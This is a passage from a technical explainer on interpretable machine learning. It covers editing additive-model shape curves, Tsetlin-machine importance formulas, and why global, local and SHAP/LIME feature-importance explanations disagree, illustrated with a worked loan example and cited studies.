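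Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model of 46 features and 10 feature pairs. They trained it on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but this time the pattern was visible in one curve. An expert could set that curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

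The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive treatment was the cause here too. Editing a curve after training has an advantage over deleting the asthma feature and retraining, because the new model could learn much of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

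Whether the asthma curve is wrong depends on what the model is for. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients under the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding on that care needs to know what would happen without it.

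### Repairing other curves

The way data is recorded can also make a curve wrong. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examined heart rate in a pneumonia dataset. For 91% of patients nobody had entered a heart rate, mostly because it was normal, and the data showed a 0 instead. With no recorded values between 38 and 125, the model filled the gap using the abnormal rates on either side, which added 0.22 to the predicted risk for a normal heart rate. This did no harm as long as normal rates were stored as 0, but if a hospital began to enter them, the model would overestimate the risk for those patients. The researchers lowered that part of the curve to its height at 0.

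*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets doctors make such edits by dragging parts of a curve. A physician used it on a model that predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis. The risk curve for body temperature had a peak around 96 °F that made no physiological sense, so the physician replaced it with a straight line. The curve also dipped at 103–104 °F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip because it could make very sick children look healthier than they were. The tool shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy overall and for particular groups.

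An example from earthquake engineering shows that these repairs can have a drawback. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained a model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground would spread sideways. Shallow groundwater should make this more likely, but the curve showed the opposite for groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at two of them.

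The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater depth, shaking strength and distance to the nearest river with curves that agreed with physics, and changed parts of the related pair terms. Accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The share of sites with a false alarm rose from 6.9% to 12.2%.

One site was 90 metres from a river and shook strongly, but the ground did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, and the combination of river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to its prediction. In the edited model the same combination contributed +3.2, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason, and that a factor missing from its data, such as soil type, probably protected the site.

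That may be true, but the case for this edit is weaker than the case for editing the asthma curve. With asthma, there was a known reason why the pattern would fail when doctors used the model. In Christchurch, the unedited curves predicted better on the only earthquake tested. The edited model might do better in places with different soils, but test sites from the same earthquake can't show that.

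### Points tables

The simplest additive models are risk scores that a person can add up by hand. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, learn them by combining rules that each compare one feature with one cut-off. Their table for the risk of being hospitalised with heart failure includes these rows:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 (under 50), 0.3 (50–59), 0.9 (60–69), 1.6 (70 or over) |
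| Sex | 0 (female), 0.4 (male) |
| Smoking | 0 (no), 1.1 (yes) |
| Share of blood the heart pumps out per beat | 1.9 (under 50%), 0 (50% or more) |

Each row is a shape function, and a patient's cell in that row is the local explanation. A 65-year-old man who smokes gets 0.9 + 0.4 + 1.1 = 2.4 points from the first three rows. The points are logarithms of relative risk, so 2.4 points multiply his risk by e^2.4, or about 11.

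The baseline here is a patient with no points, not the average patient. If a tenth of patients smoked, centring the smoking row on the average would give smokers +0.99 and everyone else −0.11, but the difference between them would still be 1.1.

On four classification datasets, these tables averaged 17 rules, compared with 41 for AutoScore, an established method of producing risk scores. They were usually a little less accurate than XGBoost. On the HELOC credit data, for example, their AUC was 0.776, compared with 0.801 for XGBoost. Each rule uses a single feature, so a points table could represent the bank's debt and bankruptcy terms exactly but would have to leave out t × e.

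### How a Tsetlin machine classifies

Tsetlin machines handle interactions more naturally, because they consist of rules that combine several features. Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced them in 2018.

A Tsetlin machine accepts only yes-or-no inputs, called bits, so a number must first be converted by checking whether it reaches each of a series of thresholds. With thresholds at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the value 5.5 becomes five yeses followed by five noes.

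A clause is a list of conditions joined by AND, so it fires when a case meets all of them. Each condition is either a bit ("v is at least 3") or its negation ("v is not at least 7", or v < 7). Half of the clauses are positive and vote for the class when they fire, and the other half are negative and vote against it. The machine predicts the class if the votes for it at least equal the votes against.

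Six clauses written by hand are enough to reproduce all the bank's decisions:

| Clause | Vote | Share of applicants for whom it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | Refuse | 2% |
| At least middling debt AND long loan AND self-employed | Refuse | 16.7% |
| At least middling debt AND NOT long loan AND NOT self-employed | Refuse | 16.7% |
| NOT past bankruptcy AND NOT at least middling debt | Approve | 32.7% |
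| NOT past bankruptcy AND long loan AND NOT self-employed | Approve | 24.5% |
| NOT past bankruptcy AND NOT long loan AND self-employed | Approve | 24.5% |

A trained machine finds its own clauses. For every clause and every possible condition it keeps a counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, and the clause includes the condition if the counter is in its upper half. Two kinds of feedback move the counters:

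- Type I feedback goes to clauses that vote for the case's true class. If the clause fires, the counters of conditions that the case meets usually go up. Counters of unmet conditions occasionally go down, and if the clause doesn't fire, any of its counters may go down. Over time the clause comes to match a pattern that occurs often.
- Type II feedback goes to clauses that fire and vote for the wrong class. It raises the counters of conditions that the case fails, until one of them enters the clause and stops it from firing for such cases.

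Feedback becomes rarer as the vote total for a case approaches a target, T, which leaves other clauses free to learn other patterns.

### Three expressions for three explanations

Each clause in a Tsetlin machine is readable, but there may be thousands of them. *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (Blakely and Granmo, 2020) therefore proposes three summaries that need no extra model runs.

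- Global importance: for each bit of a feature, count the positive clauses that include it, divide by the total number of clauses m, and add up the results for all of the feature's bits.
- Local importance: make the same count for one case, using only the positive clauses that fire for it, without dividing by m.
- Value range: R = [the smallest threshold in a negated condition, the largest threshold in a plain condition].

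Blakely and Granmo count plain and negated conditions separately. Adding the two together, and leaving out the division by m, gives these counts for the bank's refusals:

| Feature | All "refuse" clauses | Firing for P | Firing for Q | Average firing per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Past bankruptcy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Loan term | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Employment type | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

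The local counts match the reasons already found for refusing P and Q. They also work for the applicant with a bankruptcy, high debt and t × e = +1, whom the bank would still refuse if any single feature changed. Two clauses fire for that applicant, so all four features get credit. But the counts leave out features in an applicant's favour, such as P's low debt.

More seriously, the global count doesn't account for how often a clause fires. Suppose one feature appears in three clauses that each fire for 1% of cases, and another appears in a single clause that fires for 60%. The first feature has three times the global importance of the second, but its average local count is 0.03, compared with 0.6. In the loan machine, debt has twice the global importance of bankruptcy but about 17 times the average local count.

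The global ranking can change while every decision stays the same. If the loan machine had two extra copies of the bankruptcy clause and two extra copies of any "approve" clause, it would treat every applicant as before, but bankruptcy would move from last place to first because it would have three clauses and the others would have two. Training can produce such copies because the vote target T is the same for rare and common kinds of case.

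Adding up bits causes another distortion. "High debt" and "at least middling debt AND high debt" mean the same thing, but the second counts debt twice. A feature with many thresholds can gain more importance this way, much as impurity scores favour features with many distinct values.

### The range formula

The formula for value ranges doesn't return the values that a clause accepts. For a single clause that fires when 3 ≤ v < 7, it gives [7, 3], with the endpoints reversed, because the threshold 3 is in a plain condition and 7 is in a negated one. For two clauses, one for v < 2 and one for v ≥ 8, it gives [2, 8], the gap that neither clause covers. In the loan machine, the "refuse" clauses require at least middling debt, but the formula makes middling debt the upper end of the range and gives no lower end.

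This is probably not a misprint. Blakely and Granmo's text describes both endpoints as the formula does, and the version they published later contains the same formula. Their plots show ordinary-looking ranges, which could mean that their code computes something else. But the printed formula can also produce such ranges when there are many clauses, because at least one clause is likely to contain a low threshold in negated form and another a high threshold in plain form. The range would then show how widely the thresholds are spread, not which values favour the class.

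Swapping the roles of the two kinds of condition fixes the first example, giving [3, 7], but no single interval can describe v < 2 and v ≥ 8 together. Counting how many positive clauses would accept each value gives a safer summary. For debt, the count is 1 at the low level, because the bankruptcy clause accepts any debt, and 3 at the middling and high levels. Like the refusal rate, the count rises between low and middling debt and then stays level.

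### What Blakely and Granmo found on real data

Blakely and Granmo tested their expressions on several datasets, using a version of the machine in which clauses can have different weights, but the printed expressions omit the weights.

On breast cancer data with 30 features, the Tsetlin machine's global scores and SHAP values agreed on the relative strength of nearly all of the top ten features. The main exception was the largest perimeter of the cell nuclei, which ranked first under SHAP. However, the SHAP values came from an XGBoost model. The agreement is therefore good evidence that two models of almost equal accuracy (95.5% and 95.2%) relied on similar features, but much weaker evidence that counting clauses gives the same answer as SHAP when both are applied to the same model.

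In data on credit card fraud, the time since the first transaction was among the most important features, but its range covered every possible value for both fraudulent and honest transactions, so no part of it seemed to favour either class. An additive model that other researchers trained on the same data also had a flat curve for time. The Tsetlin machine may have used time only in combination with other features, as the bank uses the loan term. The range alone is poor evidence, though, because one clause at each end is enough to stretch it across all values.

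The third result comes from predicting house prices in California, a regression task. Over the whole model, median income and location were the most important features. For one neighbourhood in the hills near Berkeley, income and latitude ranked highest, while longitude ranked below the age of the houses and the number of bedrooms. Blakely and Granmo suggest that latitude was especially informative there because it placed the neighbourhood in the Bay Area. The local ranking can differ from the global one because it counts only the clauses that fire for that neighbourhood.

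### Tsetlin machines since 2025

Software for reading these machines has improved. *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) presents a library that prints clauses with their original feature names and thresholds, such as "worst_perimeter>=105.9", and computes global and local importance. In one test, the correct answer was yes when exactly one of two bits was on, an interaction much like t × e. Although 40% of the training labels were wrong, the machine learned the rule and classified every clean test case correctly. The clauses in that example are easy to read, but the library's benchmarks use 2,000 clauses per class for handwritten digits and 10,000 for film reviews, so most users will still depend on summaries.

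Some newer summaries also use the negative clauses. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) explains an image by adding the patterns of the positive clauses that fire and subtracting the patterns of the negative ones. In its analysis of film reviews, *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) includes negative clauses in the global scores and gives each word a direction by subtracting its negated conditions from its plain ones.

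This subtraction can hide features that appear in the loan machine's clauses. Loan term and employment type each appear once in plain form and once in negated form among the "refuse" clauses, and likewise among the "approve" clauses, so their net scores are zero. If the "approve" clauses count against refusal, debt gets 3 and bankruptcy gets 4. Counting only the "refuse" clauses had put bankruptcy last and the other three features level, so the same six clauses now give almost the opposite ranking.

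Halenka, Granmo and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of ranking a Tsetlin machine's features in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines*, including scores based on clause weights, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. They removed or replaced the top-ranked features, trained new machines, and measured how accuracy changed. Permutation importance and a chi-squared test, which measures each feature's association with the class without using the model, were most often among the five best methods. The clause-based scores often matched or beat SHAP and LIME and took much less computation. Halenka and colleagues think the simple statistical tests did well because thresholds had turned each number into several yes-or-no features, which such tests can easily rank one at a time.

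## Why do the three explanations of one model diverge?

The loan results are exact and the four features are independent, so neither sampling error nor correlation between features can cause the three explanations to conflict.

| | Debt | Past bankruptcy | Loan term | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (points of accuracy) | 21.8 | 2.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Mean absolute SHAP (score) | 0.667 | 0.157 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
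| SHAP value for P | −1 | +3.92 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| SHAP value for Q | +1 | −0.08 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in average score from lowest to highest value | +2 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Single change that would get P approved | none | clean record | none | none |
| Single change that would get Q approved | low debt | none | short loan | salaried job |

Each conflict in the table has its own cause:

- Rarity: bankruptcy comes last in both global rankings but moves P's score more than the other three features together. Few applicants have a bankruptcy, and a global score multiplies the size of an effect by how often it occurs.
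- Cancellation: loan term ties for first place by permutation importance, yet neither of its values raises the average score. A long loan counts toward refusing Q and against refusing P, and these opposite effects cancel in the average.
- The threshold: low debt takes a point off P's score, but no level of debt would get P approved, because the bankruptcy keeps the score above 0 at all of them.

### Rare values

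Suppose a yes-or-no feature adds c to the score of every case that has it, and a share p of cases do. If it doesn't interact with other features, its mean absolute SHAP value is 2c × p(1 − p). For bankruptcy, this is 2 × 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.157. If 10% of applicants had a bankruptcy, the value would be 0.72 and bankruptcy would rank first, although the scoring formula would give each applicant the same score as before.

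Other ways of averaging penalise rarity less. Squaring the SHAP values, averaging them and taking the square root gives 0.82 for debt, 0.56 for bankruptcy and 0.5 each for loan term and employment type, so bankruptcy moves up to second. Ranking features by their largest single SHAP value puts bankruptcy first.

The usual ranking puts debt first and bankruptcy last. This is also the correct local ranking for the 65% of applicants who have low or high debt and no bankruptcy. For the 33% with medium debt and no bankruptcy, debt contributes nothing and comes last. For the remaining 2%, bankruptcy comes first.

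Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2019 work on tree models, when they explained a model of mortality risk in the US population. They plotted every person's SHAP values for each feature next to its global score. Some features far down the global ranking had long tails, meaning they contributed little for most people but a great deal for a few.

*Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a later study by an overlapping team, used data on 47,261 people and 151 features. To build short risk scores, the team repeatedly removed the five features with the lowest mean absolute SHAP and retrained the model. The 20-feature model still predicted five-year mortality well, with an AUC of 0.89. But an AUC for the whole population would barely fall if the model lost a feature that matters a great deal to a few people. In the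 loan model, retraining without bankruptcy lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points but reverses the decision for two thirds of the applicants who have a bankruptcy, including P.

### Effects that cancel

Opposite effects can cancel out, depending on when a method averages. Partial dependence averages the outputs first, so the loan term's opposite effects disappear. Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance measure the size of the change for each applicant before averaging, so opposite effects don't cancel.

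Averaging signed SHAP values would not show the direction of a feature's effect. In the loan model, the signed average is zero for every feature, even debt, because SHAP values measure departures from the average applicant. The regression coefficients in Kim and colleagues' table are a better guide to direction.

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls the loss of such differences aggregation bias. A simple formula in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures how much an average curve hides. At each value x of a feature, it computes the variance of the individual effects around their average:

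H(x) = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ(x) − μ(x))²

Here hᵢ(x) is the effect for case i and μ(x) is the average effect over all n cases. Averaging H(x) over the feature's values and taking the square root gives the typical distance between an individual effect and the average effect, in the units of the output. If hᵢ is an applicant's ICE curve, shifted to average zero, the result is 0 for debt and bankruptcy, and 1 for loan term and employment type.

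Effects can also cancel between values of one feature. In Qiu and colleagues' model, both low and high levels of uric acid raised the predicted risk of death. A single coefficient could miss much of this U shape, but a curve shows it. Blood lead behaved more like the loan term. Its effect on the predicted risk varied with age and gender, so a curve for lead alone averages over those differences.

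### The threshold

A feature can also have the largest effect on a score and none at all on the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, where the system acts if the score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

When all three features are 1, the score is 22. Measured from a baseline of all zeros, the SHAP values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. A₃ has the largest SHAP value but never affects a decision, because A₁ or A₂ alone is enough to reach the threshold, and when both are 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is.

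Computing SHAP values for the decision instead gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which solves the problem in this example but not in every case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed another scoring formula that produces the same three values, although changing any one of the features, including A₃, would reverse the decision. Revealing A₃ turns the decision from no to yes in some orders and from yes to no in an equal number of others, so its contributions cancel out.

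They found a related problem with real loans. Using data on 71,938 LendingClub loans, they trained a model to predict default and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they treated the loan amount and annual income as the only features that could change. Replacing either one with its average would have been enough for approval, and each had a SHAP value of 0.5 for the decision. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but each feature's SHAP value was still 0.5.

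### Road accidents in Addis Ababa

Global and local explanations also differ for classifiers trained on real data, though it is harder to tell by how much. In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) trained a random forest on 12,316 road accidents in Addis Ababa to predict their severity. They generated counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a severe accident that the model classifies as minor, and measured a feature's importance as the share of counterfactuals in which its value changed.

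The global scores come from 10 counterfactuals for each of 200 severe accidents. The driver's experience changed in 34% of these counterfactuals, the cause of the accident in 33% and the type of road surface in 10%. The regional scores come from the same procedure applied to groups of five similar accidents. Inexperience was the most important feature among drivers with less than a year's experience, while the weather was the most important in a group of accidents in the rain.

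The global and regional scores had a correlation of 0.50 for the inexperienced drivers and 0.35 for a group with more than ten years' experience. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that explanations based on global patterns may not generalise to every part of the data.

Five accidents are too few to show this convincingly. For most features, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across accidents, while the nine global scores had a standard deviation of only 0.07. Given those figures, five accidents chosen at random from the whole dataset would typically produce a correlation of about 0.6, only a little higher than the two reported correlations. The results for experienced drivers are also inconsistent. The text describes weather as unusually important for them, but the table implies that weather changed in 14% of their counterfactuals, compared with 22% globally.

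The rain result is easier to believe because it resembles the bankruptcy case. Changing the weather can make an accident less severe only if the weather was bad to begin with.

### Features inside a language model

A stronger test of local and global scores compares both with the effect of switching a feature off. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran this test inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates those numbers into a larger set of features, most of which are inactive (zero) for any given text. Researchers can often link an active feature to a recognisable pattern in the text.

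The experiment used 32,768 such features and sentences from film reviews:

1. Train a classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a sentence is positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained one linear probe and one small neural network.
2. Compute SHAP values for the probe's predictions. A feature's local score is its SHAP value for one sentence, and its global score is its average SHAP value, signs included, over 2,000 sentences.
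3. For each of 100 sentences, take the features that rank in the top 20 by either score.
4. Set each of these features to zero inside the language model, and record how much this changes the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, once for the size of the effects and once for their direction.

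A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the features in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the scores had to predict | Linear probe, local | Linear probe, global | Neural probe, local | Neural probe, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all chosen features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, all chosen features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
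| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The local scores ranked features by importance much better than the global scores when inactive features were included, mainly because they showed whether a feature was present in the sentence. Many features with high global scores were inactive in the sentence being explained, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Among active features, the local advantage disappeared. The two scores were not significantly different for the linear probe, and the global score was clearly better for the neural one.

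The local scores still predicted direction better, although their correlations were only 0.09 to 0.14. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction that the local scores contain.

This is true of the average they used, but the sign of that average carried little information in the first place. For the linear probe, a feature's global score equals its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its average activity in the 2,000 sentences and its average activity in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets were random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. All 100 test sentences also shared the same global scores, so one unlucky baseline sample could have reversed the same signs across all of them. That may be why the correlations for direction fell so far below zero.

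In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised the features' activity instead of removing it. The linear probe's weights, which are also global, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects. A global score can therefore retain the direction of a feature's effect if it doesn't average positive and negative SHAP values together.

### Must a global score be the average of the local ones?

One way to prevent conflicts would be to require the global and local scores to fit together. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, ask whether this is possible. They describe an importance score as two steps. A value function ν first gives every set of features S a value, either for one case x or for the whole population X. A formula φ then turns those values into a score for each feature f. They make two demands:

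- Value consistency: ν(X, S) = E[ν(x, S)]. The value of a set of features for the population is the average of its values for single cases.
- Importance consistency: φ(ν(X), f) = E[φ(ν(x), f)]. A feature's global score is the average of its local scores.

The paper's motivating example is a loan repayment model whose explanation would be confusing, because age is crucial overall but is not a factor for any particular person.

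They combine these demands with three others, which earlier researchers had proposed for scores that describe data. A feature must score at least as much as it adds to all the other features together. Removing other features from the analysis must never raise its score. And the score must be the smallest that meets those two conditions. Only one formula satisfies all three, the largest contribution that the feature makes to any set:

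MCI(f) = max over S of [ν(S ∪ {f}) − ν(S)]

MCI stands for marginal contribution importance. Harel and colleagues prove that it is incompatible with the two consistency demands, using two cases and two features, f₀ and f₁:

| Features known | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₀ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| f₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In case 1, f₀ contributes most when f₁ is already known, raising the value from 1 to 2. In case 2, it contributes most on its own, raising the value from 0 to 1. Its local score is 1 in both cases, so its global score should be 1. But in the column of averages, f₀ never adds more than 0.5. Averaging the values first lowers the maximum because f₀ makes its largest contribution to a different set in each case.

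The Shapley formula avoids the contradiction because it takes an average instead of a maximum. It gives f₀ a score of 0.5 in each case and 0.5 for the averages. The theorem therefore rules out MCI, but not SHAP, as a score that is consistent across levels.

Meeting this consistency requirement is not always useful, though. When the value is the model's score, the consistent global version of SHAP is the signed average, which is zero for every feature in the loan model. When the value is the reduction in loss, the consistent version is SAGE, which is informative. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't meet the requirement because it drops the signs, but it still prevents the situation in the repayment example because it can be above zero only if at least one person's SHAP value is not zero.

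Mixing methods can again make a feature seem to matter overall but never in any real case. In the nine-point grid, the SHAP value of x₁ was zero for every real case, but its permutation importance is 3 if the loss is squared error.

Harel and colleagues' second theorem concerns the requirement that a model's importance scores match the data's whenever the model predicts perfectly. Suppose the data contain a person's height in both centimetres and inches, and height alone determines the outcome. One perfect model could use only the centimetres and another only the inches. SHAP gives an unused feature a score of zero, so the data's score for each column would have to be zero, and height would have no importance.

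This result matters more in practice because real data often contain nearly duplicate columns. It means that a score for one model can't also serve as a score for the data, though it doesn't make either model's explanation wrong. This supports choosing between marginal and conditional replacement according to the question being asked.

### What to check when two accounts conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for two local methods that disagree. The analyst confirms that both explain the same output with the same features, compares their baselines and their ways of replacing missing features, and measures their approximation errors. Only if all of these match do the methods really disagree. A conflict between global, local and value-range accounts calls for a few more checks. The order below starts with those that need the least extra work:

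1. Output scale. Find out whether both accounts explain the score, the probability or the decision. Middling debt is neutral for the loan score but not for the refusal rate.
2. Rarity. Count how many cases have the value in question, and report the average effect for those cases separately. For bankruptcy this gives 3.92 points for 2% of applicants.
3. Sign. Compare the direction of the effect among cases with the same value. High debt raises every applicant's score, but a long loan raises some and lowers others.
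4. Interactions. Look for a second feature that explains the split. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each level of the second feature. For loan term, the second feature is employment type.
5. Correlated features. See whether other features carry much of the same information, and compare marginal with conditional replacement.
6. Estimation noise. Repeat the calculation with new samples and retrained models.

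An ordinary correlation coefficient can miss curved relationships in the fifth check. Qiu and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome from one feature, then train another to reproduce those predictions from a second feature. They repeat this with the features swapped and calculate a distance that is 0 if the features are interchangeable for the task and about 1 if they are unrelated. The method would fail for the loan term, because a model that saw only the loan term would make the same prediction for everyone.

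If some features overlap, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting SHAP values with marginal replacement by default for models of tabular data. They would also discuss the conditional version when the correlation is built into the data, for example when one column is a function of another. Conditional scores will probably produce a longer list of important features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues warn that Shapley-based scores can give most features some credit, making the list unmanageable.

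Sampling noise can change which features rank highest, even when the model stays the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated an advertiser that used a model to find users over 50 from their Facebook likes, and asked why the model had picked out a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. They estimated the SHAP values five times, from 4,100 samples each, and only Paul McCartney's page was in the top three in every run. The top three became stable only with eight times as many samples.

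Retraining adds more variation, especially when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) notes that averaging over cases reduces this variation, and infers that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones. But this inference assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged. For P, bankruptcy leads debt by 2.92 points in absolute value, while in the global ranking debt leads bankruptcy by only 0.51, so it would take much more noise to change the order for P.

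Two explanations can agree and both be wrong about the model. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's neural probe, the rankings from SHAP and two other attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the effects measured inside the language model at only 0.20 to 0.28.

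## Why do two methods that answer the same question disagree?

For Q, past bankruptcy ranks last under SHAP and first under LIME. Both methods explain a single prediction, so the difference between global and local explanations can't account for this disagreement.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave such conflicts their usual name, the "disagreement problem", in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, compared six local methods on eight models and four datasets, and ran a user study on how people choose between conflicting explanations.

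Of the 25 interviewees, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. Instead, they checked whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

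### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only each explanation's top k features, those with the largest absolute values. The last two columns below compare SHAP with LIME at its default kernel width, for k = 2.

| Measure | What it computes | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both explanations include | 1 | 0.5 |
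| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both include in the same position | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same sign | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same position and sign | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all chosen features | 1 | −0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 1 | 0.5 |

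The two methods agree completely about P, but for Q only debt is in both methods' top two features. They disagree about Q because LIME compares Q's clean record with a bankruptcy, while SHAP compares it with the average record. The choice of comparison hardly matters for P, because the average record is almost clean.

### What the 2022 comparison found

LIME and KernelSHAP work by altering the inputs. The other four methods use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a feature changes by a tiny amount.

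The recidivism data describe criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predict their COMPAS score, a rating of the risk of reoffending. Six methods form 15 pairs. For the neural network, 10 of these pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants in the 2022 preprint, and 14 did in a later revision. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

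On images, LIME and KernelSHAP both scored patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. The close agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP may therefore be due as much to the coarse features as to the methods.

Some pairs of methods agreed on the recidivism data regardless of the model. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case. Gradient times Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. But the methods in the first pair disagreed with those in the second.

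The loan formula shows why, if we treat its features as continuous. For Q, the gradient is 4 for bankruptcy and 1 for each other feature, so bankruptcy ranks first. Q's value for bankruptcy is 0, so Gradient times Input gives bankruptcy 0 and ranks it last. Both calculations are exact, but the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, while the product measures how much the feature's value adds to the score. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) therefore argues that gradients can't serve as the correct answer when judging methods that divide the output among the features.

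### How people chose

In the user study, 25 people saw five pairs of conflicting explanations from the recidivism network and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient times Input in only 7%. Three reasons came up repeatedly:

- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation fitted the participant's intuition better (32%).
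- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

The second reason is the most worrying because people who pick the more intuitive explanation will tend to reject the one that reveals something odd in the model, such as a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma.

Fourteen participants had met the problem in their own work. Seven of them settled it with rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to settle it. People seem to choose methods hardly more systematically now. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 53% had picked their method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Asked about difficulties, 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

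### Measurements since 2025

Newer studies separate causes of disagreement that the 2022 comparison mixed together. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP gave the same top ten features, while LIME's top ten included only six of them. The three versions use the same formula, so most of the disagreement came from how the methods define importance, not from how they were programmed.

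Two runs of the same method can also disagree if their settings differ. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes how masking an image with a grey square highlights different areas depending on the square's size.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how sorting numerical features into bins affects SHAP and LIME. With three bins, SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same case. The top three features never changed rank under either method.

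Other disagreements arise because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. No explanation method would resolve this disagreement, because the models use their inputs differently.

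### Three choices that define a method

For a single fixed model, Fumagalli and colleagues trace the differences to three choices:

- How to remove a feature: by setting it to a fixed baseline value, by marginal replacement or by conditional replacement.
- Which behaviour to measure: one prediction, the variance of the model's output, or its loss.
- How much of each interaction to credit to a feature: none, a share, or all of it.

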